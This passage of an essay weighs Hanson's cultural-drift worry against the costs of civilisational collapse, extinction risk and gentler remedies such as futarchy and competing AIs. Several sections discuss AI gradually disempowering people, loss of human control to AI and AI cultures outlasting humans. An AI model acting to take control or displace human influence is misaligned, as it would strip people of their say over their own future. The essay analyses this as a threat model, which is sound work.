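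Bostrom thinks people can sensibly give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. For general protection, he thinks the world would need police who could stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, and global institutions strong enough to restrain states. He leaves open whether this would be worth the risk of tyranny. A collapse into villages would destroy what little such policing and global governance exists. Villagers would be safe only because they were too poor to do much harm, and their descendants would face the same inventions again with weaker institutions.

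Nobody knows whether the world is vulnerable in this sense, though Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it isn't. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen used to assume something like this but has come to doubt it. To show how hard a danger can be to foresee, he imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air and magnesium for sand, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then any of them could start one that burned across the planet. The example shows that such a danger is possible, but it isn't evidence that Earth has one.

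Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance. His argument for what a collapse might achieve is based only on drift.

### From collapse to extinction

A collapse into farming villages could make humanity safer only if people survived the collapse. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation, considering three catastrophes of increasing severity.

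| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction, in her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the first catastrophe would cause a worldwide collapse, because four billion people could probably keep power, water and industrial farming going in at least some places. If those systems did fail everywhere, she expects people to fight over the remaining food until few enough survived for the supplies to last. Those supplies would feed billions of people for a year at most, but might feed hundreds of millions or fewer for up to a decade, which would give some of them time to learn to farm. One to two billion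 people already live by subsistence farming, and even if only a tenth of them could carry on, they would be far more than enough to continue the species.

Inexperienced survivors might lack local knowledge, as Strain's party did in Panama. Rodriguez took Henrich's stories of explorers who died because they lacked such knowledge and checked whether a popular survival handbook contained it. She found nearly all of it, or a close substitute. A handbook could therefore help, but a starving person would still have to find the right plant and prepare it correctly.

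Her strongest argument is statistical. Suppose the survivors live in n separate groups and each has a chance p of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

pⁿ.

If survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 such groups, it would be 45 percent, but only about 1 in 5,000 if each group's chance of dying out were 90 percent. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A population can recover from even smaller numbers. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from a group of roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

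The argument is weaker if one cause could kill every group. If c is the chance of such a cause, the chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

If c, the chance that a shared cause destroys every group, is 2 percent, the chance of extinction is at least 2 percent however many groups there are. Three billion villagers would live in about three million villages, and the chance of all of those failing separately would be practically zero. Nearly all of the risk would come from shared causes, such as a long darkening of the sky or an engineered pathogen released before the collapse. Separation would protect villages from most contagious diseases, but it wouldn't protect them from a loss of sunlight.

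A commenter on Rodriguez's study agreed that direct extinction is very unlikely but expected the aftermath to be worse than she did. Hungry people might hunt and gather the best wild foods to extinction, and if there were too little food and people shared it equally, everyone would starve. Fear of infection could also limit cooperation to groups of about a hundred people, which the commenter thought would probably have to live by hunting and gathering.

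Rodriguez left out later catastrophes and centuries of stagnation, which matter more for a world that stays in villages. Baum and colleagues point out that a small group on a remote island could survive for many generations and still die out through disease, a natural disaster or fighting. They think such a group is unlikely to last for thousands or millions of years. Billions of villagers spread over several continents would be much safer, so the death toll of the original collapse would affect the risk of extinction long afterwards.

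### How often nature would end a species like ours

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the natural risk from how long people have already survived. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If their risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the researchers regard a higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the limit mentioned earlier, the chance would have been 10 percent, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and the same calculation for that period gives a likely limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. The method covers every natural cause, including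 those nobody has thought of.

Humanity's long survival could be a misleading guide to the risk of extinction, because only a species that has survived can assess that risk. Even a dangerous world might contain a few lucky species with long pasts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if extinction were common, the lucky species would mostly be those that developed science quickly, so their pasts would be short. In the researchers' simplest model, correcting for this bias raises the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

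The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins repeat Seth Baum's warning that the limits don't account for how natural shocks could interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Villagers would have fewer such systems to lose, so the limits probably apply better to them than to people today.

If the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 87,000 a year, a thousand years of village life would carry a risk of about 1.1 percent. At 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be about 0.1 percent. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe per century is roughly 1 in 550 a year. If he is about right, a village world would be more than 150 times safer from existential catastrophe each year than the present one. This is the best argument that villages would be safer, though it assumes that people later recover.

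If villagers never recovered, even a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 would leave them only about a one-in-three chance of lasting a million years.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

An industrial civilisation could learn to prevent some natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A small push is enough if it comes early, because changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second twenty years before an impact would move it by at least 6,000 kilometres, nearly the radius of the Earth. But somebody first has to find the asteroid, calculate its path and launch a rocket. Villagers might be unable to deflect an asteroid even if they inherited a printed list of dangerous ones.

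Asteroids would probably not matter much within a thousand years. One at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which makes the chance of a hit in a thousand years about 1 in 500. One at least five kilometres wide hits about once in six million years, which makes the chance about 1 in 6,000. Researchers mostly worry about extinction from the larger ones, and some think people would survive even an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers have also worked out the paths of about 95 percent of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, and Ord put the chance that one hits in the next century at about 1 in 120,000.

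A very large volcanic eruption is more likely. Estimates of how often a volcano throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million years. The chance of at least one such eruption in any given thousand years is between about 0.1 and 6 percent. Such an eruption would be unlikely to end the species. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, was the most severe in two million years, yet archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

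A major volcanic eruption could still starve a great many villagers. After Tambora erupted in 1815, harvests failed across much of western Europe, and merchants brought in grain from Russia. Villages without ships or merchants would have only their own stores, even if another continent had plenty. The modern world has prepared little for such an eruption, but judging by the famine models, trade and rationing could save a large share of the people who would otherwise starve.

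### Abandoned warheads and reactors

Villagers would also inherit dangers that no earlier farming society faced. Nine countries held about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023. Many would stop working properly within a few decades, because their explosives and electronics age and they rely on tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every twelve years.

The years just after the collapse would therefore be the most dangerous. Rodriguez thinks people who could barely feed themselves would probably be unable to use such weapons, and that no attack could reach survivors scattered around the world. She is less confident if all the survivors live in one region, such as Australia after a nuclear winter, because one side might attack the other without realising that the fallout would make the whole region uninhabitable.

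Plutonium lasts far longer than a working warhead, and half of it would remain after 24,000 years. Producing such material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so a recovering state that found an old stockpile might have nuclear weapons long before it could have made them from scratch.

If industry failed suddenly, many of the world's roughly 440 civilian power reactors could soon be at risk of meltdown. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at about 6 percent of full power at first and less than 1 percent a day later. Most reactors need working pumps to keep the fuel cool, and their emergency generators typically have enough fuel for about a week. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down within days after a tsunami knocked out their power supply. In a slow decline, operators would have years to close their reactors and let the fuel cool.

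Rodriguez does not expect meltdowns on a large scale, and even if they happened, they would leave much of the world habitable. The Chernobyl disaster contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, and only a small part of that severely enough to kill people. Australia covers almost three million square miles and has one reactor. But villagers near a damaged plant would be worse off than people near Chernobyl were, because they might be unable to detect the radiation and would have to eat whatever grew on the contaminated land.

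### Six possible futures

Baum and colleagues compare possible futures as "trajectories", the paths that some measure of civilisation, such as population or total welfare, takes over time. In extinction, the measure falls to zero. After a collapse, it may stay low for a long time, recover, or fall again in a second disaster. New technology could raise total welfare far above today's level, or push it below zero if, for example, a few people or machines used the technology to enslave everyone else.

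Lasting totalitarian rule could put humanity on one of these bad paths while keeping industry intact. Bostrom warns that if a dangerous ideology captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Such a world would also have only one culture, unlike Hanson's village world, which would have many.

People could also lose control to AI gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. People might stay comfortable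 for a while but lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible and could end in extinction.

The table compares these futures with the ones that could follow a collapse or decline. The figures for remaining value come from the earlier rough calculation, and the other entries are judgements.

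| Future | Early deaths | Could people reverse it? | Effect on drift | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | No | Ends along with culture | None |
| Permanent stagnation in villages | About 4 to 6 billion if the collapse is sudden | No | Selection resumes slowly, mainly on village norms | About a tenth |
| Village collapse with recovery | About 4 to 6 billion | Yes, over centuries or millennia | Pauses, then probably returns | Nearly all, if the next civilisation is as good |
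| Slow decline | Few, though billions fewer births | Probably, while industry still works | High-fertility groups correct low birth rates, but other norms may get worse | Probably most, if growth resumes |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Anywhere from few to very many | Only with great difficulty | No rival cultures, so no selection between them | Perhaps a good deal, or less than nothing |
| Loss of human control to AI | Anywhere from none to everyone | Probably not | Human norms have little influence on what happens | From none to a great deal, depending on what the AI does |

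A collapse into farming villages followed by recovery would be much better than extinction, and probably better than permanent tyranny. But nobody could choose that outcome, because nobody could control how far a collapse went or whether people recovered.

### When a delay would help

A thousand safe years in villages would not make humanity safer overall if people then rebuilt industry and destroyed themselves. Let r be the chance that the present civilisation ends in an existential catastrophe, and s the same chance for the next one. Let u be the chance that survivors of a collapse never rebuild, either because they die out or because they stay in villages. A collapse lowers the total risk only if

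u + (1 − u)s < r.

If u is 5 percent, in line with MacAskill's estimate, and r is one in six, Ord's figure for the next century alone, a collapse lowers the risk only if s is below about 12 percent. That means the next civilisation would have to be at least a quarter less likely to destroy itself than this one. If r is one in two, it would need to be only about a twentieth less likely to do so. If r is 1 percent, a collapse raises the risk even if the next civilisation is perfectly safe.

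The case for a collapse therefore looks strongest to someone who thinks this civilisation is very likely to destroy itself, for instance through AI. But stopping the development of dangerous AI would give the same protection while leaving farms and hospitals running. A collapse might also result from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which are among the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

There is little reason to expect the next civilisation to be safer. Warnings and slower growth might help it with new weapons as well as with drift. But its people could learn from old books how to make dangerous things before they had institutions to control them. They might also find plutonium ready to use while hundreds of new states were competing for land and had no treaties with one another.

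## Less destructive remedies for drift

Someone who accepted all these costs and dangers could still defend a collapse if nothing else would stop drift. Hanson looks for a better remedy in his blog post *How Fix Cultural Drift?* He would much rather restore variety and selection in a world that stays rich, healthy and peaceful.

### Eight ways to change the conditions

The eight changes in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* each improve one of the four conditions in Hanson's theory. A village collapse would cause several of these changes at once.

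| Change | What it would involve | Condition it improves | Part of a village collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of poverty | Premodern rates of hunger and disease | Stronger selection | Yes |
| Return of war | Premodern rates of death and destruction in war | Stronger selection | Probably |
| Markets everywhere | Businesses shape marriage, children, law and government | Stronger selection | No |
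| Competing AIs | Human-level AIs earn bare subsistence and develop their own cultures | Stronger selection | No |
| Fragmented world | Dozens or more insular cultures trade but have little other contact | More variety | Yes, but without the trade |
| Slower growth | The economy doubles every 200 years instead of every 20 | Slower change in circumstances | Yes, and slower still |
| Shame for activists | People treat their culture as sacred and look down on anyone who campaigns to change it | Less change from within | Perhaps, once the early upheaval had passed |
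| Return to old norms | People take up the main norms of a culture that was successful before 1700 | Less change from within | Not by itself |

The case for combining them is that their effects multiply in the lag model. But poverty and war would cause nearly all the deaths, while slower growth would provide much of the benefit. In the earlier example, if the economy doubled every 200 years, the gap between norms and circumstances would keep widening, but at about a tenth of the present speed. That would give other remedies centuries to take effect.

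Slower growth has drawbacks too. Over a century, an economy that doubles every 20 years grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 200 years grows by about 40 percent. Hanson expects wages to fall to subsistence at the slower rate, presumably because a population growing faster than about 0.35 percent a year would outgrow the economy. Wages need not fall this way while births are below replacement. The bigger problem is that every major country would have to agree to slow down, because any country that kept innovating would become richer and better armed than the others.

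### What the polls can show

Hanson asked his followers to compare the eight changes by how desirable each was, how much it would help, how easy it would be and how likely it was to happen. Markets everywhere and a fragmented world ranked highest overall. Respondents liked shaming activists and returning to old norms, but thought both extremely hard to achieve. The three lowest-ranked changes, apparently competing AIs and the returns of poverty and war, were also the least desired. Competing AIs came last, which surprised Hanson because people often tell him that AI will fix everything.

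Respondents ranked the changes in the same order overall as they did for how much each would help. So they seem to have thought that the harshest parts of a collapse would do less against drift than any of the gentler changes. But their dislike of those parts may have influenced their answers, because people who hate an idea tend to doubt that it would work.

In a separate poll, 31 percent wanted some better form of government to deal with the problem, 28 percent wanted to reverse particular trends, and 20 percent wanted to change the conditions of cultural evolution. The other 21 percent favoured none of these or thought the problem wasn't worth solving.

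*Drift Poll Winner* describes an earlier set of polls that compared 16 scenarios. Hanson converts the answers into a score for each scenario. The 943 answers about desirability fitted this method badly, and his best fit treated 18 percent of them as random, so he trusts only the top few places. "Rational culture", in which people treat their inherited values as provisional, came first. A return to older norms came second, and paying parents was perhaps third.

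The scores are relative, so one remedy would rank first even if all eight were hopeless. The respondents follow Hanson, and many probably learned about drift from him. The scores can therefore show which remedies appeal to sympathetic readers, but not whether any would work. That appeal matters a little because most of the remedies need willing participants.

### Separate cultures that still trade

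In a fragmented world, regions would keep trading grain, medicines and machines but greatly reduce travel and conversation with one another. Norms on marriage and children could then diverge while everyone kept access to vaccines. If one region's norms led it into decline, the others could carry on.

The effect on innovation is uncertain. *Paradox of diversity* argues that cultural differences give people more ideas to combine but make it harder to communicate and coordinate. Insular regions would have different ideas but few chances to combine them.

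The main obstacle is keeping people apart. Japan's rulers did this from the 1630s to the 1850s by allowing European trade only through Dutch merchants on a small island at Nagasaki, and by forbidding their subjects to leave the country on pain of death. So a country can trade for two centuries with little cultural contact, but Japan's isolation ended soon after American warships arrived. A modern government would also have to block films and phones.

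Fragmentation also would not strengthen selection, and dozens of cultures is not many. At the odds in the earlier example, there is only about a 5 percent chance that any of fifty cultures would suit future conditions. After the polls, Hanson suggested concentrating on fragmentation and markets, but by July 2026 he had set fragmentation aside.

Hanson also likes a milder version that he calls "deep multiculturalism", in which people with very different basic values live near one another, trade and share a government. But people use whatever they share to impose their values on everyone else. The United States began with widely differing local laws, and moral crusaders then repeatedly used national law to override them. He says he has no idea how to prevent this.

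### New insular communities

People could instead found new groups like the Amish, each with its own norms. The groups that had many children and kept them as members would grow. Adults could join by choice, and no government would have to organise anything.

But very few such groups survive. Hanson says that only a handful of the many thousands of cults over the centuries have lasted. If the success rate is one in a thousand, getting twenty lasting communities would take 20,000 attempts. A successful community would also stay small for a long time. One that started with 200 people and doubled every twenty years would need about 220 years to reach the present size of the Amish.

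*Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds that most unusual communities aren't insular enough, so their children join the mainstream. A government could subsidise more insular ones, but voters hate cults and would be unlikely to accept this.

The children are also the main moral problem, since they don't choose the experiment. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and a teenager with that little schooling has fewer ways to make a living outside. A state could tolerate many more such groups while insisting that their children get a decent education and a real chance to leave. More of the children would then leave, so some groups would probably fail.

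### Markets in family life and government

In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson says he wants for-profit ventures with share prices, hostile takeovers and managers whose pay depends on results. He distinguishes this from free choice, which most people in rich countries already have in whom to marry and how to bring up their children. Competition between these ventures could provide selection without famine, because a company that does badly goes bankrupt and its staff find other jobs.

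One of his proposals would give parents a share of the taxes their children pay as adults, which they could keep or sell. If a child pays $10,000 a year from age 22 to 61, a one-tenth share would bring in $40,000. At the child's birth, an investor who wanted a return of 3 percent a year would pay about $12,400 for that share, and one who wanted 7 percent would pay about $3,200.

Interest rates therefore affect how much investors will put into children, or into anything else that pays off late. Hanson would lower rates by letting lightly taxed foundations reinvest their income for generations. He expects such foundations to eventually own most of the world's capital and push returns down to the economy's growth rate. That would make investors more patient, but most of the world's wealth would then be managed under rules written by founders who died long ago.

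He would also let companies govern towns or larger areas, perhaps with citizenship that people could sell. A desperate person might then sell the right to live in her own country.

The main obstacle is that most people hate the idea of mixing profit with family life. They also have some reason to doubt that more markets would fix a problem markets helped cause. Hanson accepts in *Capitalism, Govt Causes Culture Woes?* that markets may have done more than governments to create the wealth and peace that weakened selection. But he argues that business changed technology and work too fast for the rest of life to keep up, and that if businesses ran everything, everything could adapt at the same speed.

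That might work for medicine, but profit is a poor guide to whether a culture will last. An investor who owned a share of the future taxes of ten thousand children would want them to become productive adults, whether or not they had happy childhoods or wanted families. Hanson mentions in *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* that full capitalism might raise birth rates through "industrial orphanages". If companies raised children mainly for revenue, this remedy would seriously harm the children, who never agreed to it.

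A government could avoid most of this by paying parents and forbidding them to sell the claim. Hanson thinks paying parents is worthwhile even if it doesn't solve drift. It probably wouldn't, because it addresses only low fertility.

### Government by betting market

In futarchy, citizens vote on goals, and the government uses betting markets to choose policies that would achieve them. Suppose a country measures its success by a score out of 100. For each proposed policy, traders bet on the future score in two markets. Bets in the first count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the second count only if it doesn't. If traders expect a score of 62 with the policy and 60 without it, the government adopts the policy and cancels the bets in the second market.

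To prevent collapse, Hanson would base perhaps 30 percent of a policy's score on a distant goal, such as the earliest possible date when a million people live in space. Ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure would make up the rest. A policy that lowered the ordinary part of the score by one point would then have to raise the space part by at least 2.3 points to compensate. A collapsed civilisation can't keep a million people in space, so traders should favour policies that prevent a collapse. Hanson wants citizens to treat the goal as sacred, so that they are proud to make sacrifices for it and ashamed to abandon it.

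However, the mechanism seems badly suited to drift. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson says it is better at stopping a few big mistakes than at preventing a gradual decline caused by many small decisions, and drift is that kind of decline. He also admits in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* that even the best experts have little idea which policies would change culture in the right way. Traders would therefore have little knowledge for a market to collect.

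The prices can also be misleading. If a government would adopt emergency powers only in a crisis, traders will expect a low score whenever it adopts them, even if the powers would help.

Small trials of futarchy have begun. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reported that several cryptocurrency organisations and an Indian health agency were testing it. Hanson proposes practising on company cultures next. Traders would bet on the links between a firm's policies, measures of its culture and its share price, and each could concentrate on the links she understood best.

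Companies would be a useful place to learn how to change a culture, but they also show how hard it is. Hanson says that firms' programmes to change their cultures often take five years and fail two-thirds of the time, even though chief executives have great power and strong reasons to succeed. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would give about a 70 percent chance of at least one success, but a society might need generations to find out whether even one attempt had worked. Hanson also says that only the constant arrival of new firms keeps the average company culture good, which suggests that replacing firms does more than trying to change their cultures.

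Futarchy might even reduce cultural variety. Hanson expects it to make organisations larger and perhaps lead to a world government, and one of his readers pointed out that this would leave fewer distinct cultures. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that any device for locking in good values would work just as well for people who want to lock in low birth rates.

### Steering culture on purpose

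Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that to steer culture deliberately, people would have to learn how to manage cultures, build governments that can reach the goals they set, and come to value adaptation. He thinks the change in values would be the hardest. For small groups, he suggests markets that estimate how well each group will be doing in a few centuries. A group's leaders would earn more when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

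Social scientists don't yet know enough to do this reliably. Schimmelpfennig and Muthukrishna point out that policies that worked in one place often fail in another because culture and other circumstances differ. They see cultural evolution as a way to study the problem, so the theory behind Hanson's worry may also help with the remedy.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a similar programme in his 1971 book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. He wanted a science of behaviour that could design cultures able to survive, and he thought people's attachment to freedom and dignity stood in the way. He recognised that somebody would have to control the controllers, and he proposed trusting scientists because other scientists quickly check their results. In *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, Hanson replies that giving academics total power over society looks very risky. He has a bit more hope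 for futarchy but says that even with it "a great risk would remain".

Romania is one example of this risk. In 1966 its communist government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and births nearly doubled within a year. They then fell for most of the next two decades as women found illegal ways to end pregnancies, and about 10,000 women died as a result. Despite having a clear goal and great power, the government achieved only a brief rise in births, and its cruel policy outlasted that rise.

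Steering need not involve force. Hanson has suggested giving people prestige for their number of grandchildren instead of their professional success. He worries that people would praise this standard but still admire professional success. That seems likely, but trying the idea would hurt hardly anyone.

### AIs that compete

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson is more optimistic than he used to be about one remedy, which requires AI that is broadly as capable as people, or computer emulations of human brains, before the present civilisation falls. At its present pace, AI will probably reach that level in time.

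He is hopeful because most people refuse to let businesses run family life but seem to mind much less when businesses run AIs. A company whose AIs worked badly together would lose money and close, while a successful company could copy its entire AI workforce, including its habits, within hours. Human cultures take generations to do anything similar. Selection between AI cultures could therefore be strong and fast.

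Hanson sees two ways this could fail. People might love AIs too much and give them the kind of rights that protect human workers from competition. People might also fear AIs so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture, which would prevent AI cultures from becoming more adaptive. He hopes for an attitude somewhere in between.

He was more doubtful earlier, in *Finish The Industrial Revolution, Or Bust*, which asks why an AI culture modelled on human culture would avoid a broken process of cultural evolution. He now points to competition, but selection also needs variety. If a few companies supplied the models behind most AIs, those AIs might share faults even if the businesses using them competed fiercely.

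The most serious objection is that the remedy might preserve adaptive cultures without preserving people. A reader on Overcoming Bias points out that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things. An AI is adaptive in a market if it earns money for its owner and so gets copied, whether or not it helps any human culture or family last. A company could do very well by this standard after dismissing every human employee. That could lead to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

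Another reader compares selection to a river, which gives a canyon "a shape, not an aim". AIs would also change the markets that select them, so nobody could predict what kind of culture would eventually win. Some readers think AIs might be the only way for intelligence to last if human cultures fail. But most people who want to save their civilisation want humans to be part of it, and a remedy that left no humans would be worse than a village collapse, which would at least leave billions alive.

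This makes Hanson's middle course very hard to find. The legal controls that he counts as a failure are also what might keep AIs working for people. AIs may inherit the drift in human norms if the controls are tight, but with loose controls, AI cultures may flourish while human cultures go on drifting or disappear.

### Whether any of them is a better bet

None of these remedies looks likely to end drift by itself. Hanson thinks most of them require a group to resist the norms of the wider world, so they would tend to fail together. If five remedies each had an independent 5 percent chance of working, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one did. Because they share a weakness, the real chance would be lower.

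These remedies are still better bets than a collapse. A city can try futarchy and abandon it, and a failed commune leaves the rest of the world as it was. People can learn from each failure and try something else. If all of them fail, the present civilisation may decline as Hanson predicts, but it would have lost little by trying. A collapse would kill billions at the start and end most of the research that might find a better remedy.

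Drastic remedies may also be unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets and democracy have repeatedly averted predicted crises, and that writers on the long-term future underestimate their ability to do so. Hanson could answer that those crises were easier to notice than a slow change in norms, but low birth rates are easy to notice too, and governments have only begun to experiment with large payments to parents.

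Some of the remedies would not be worth adopting even if they worked. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who lives near ultra-Orthodox Jews says their lives are not that bad, and sees no sense in giving up free time, comfort and personal choice now to prevent a future that lacks them. This objection applies to any remedy that would leave people worse off than the Amish or Haredi successors Hanson expects. Paying parents and letting adults found new communities clearly would not. Sealed borders, rule by an autocrat who cannot be removed, and childhoods run for profit probably would, and a famine that kills half of humanity certainly would.
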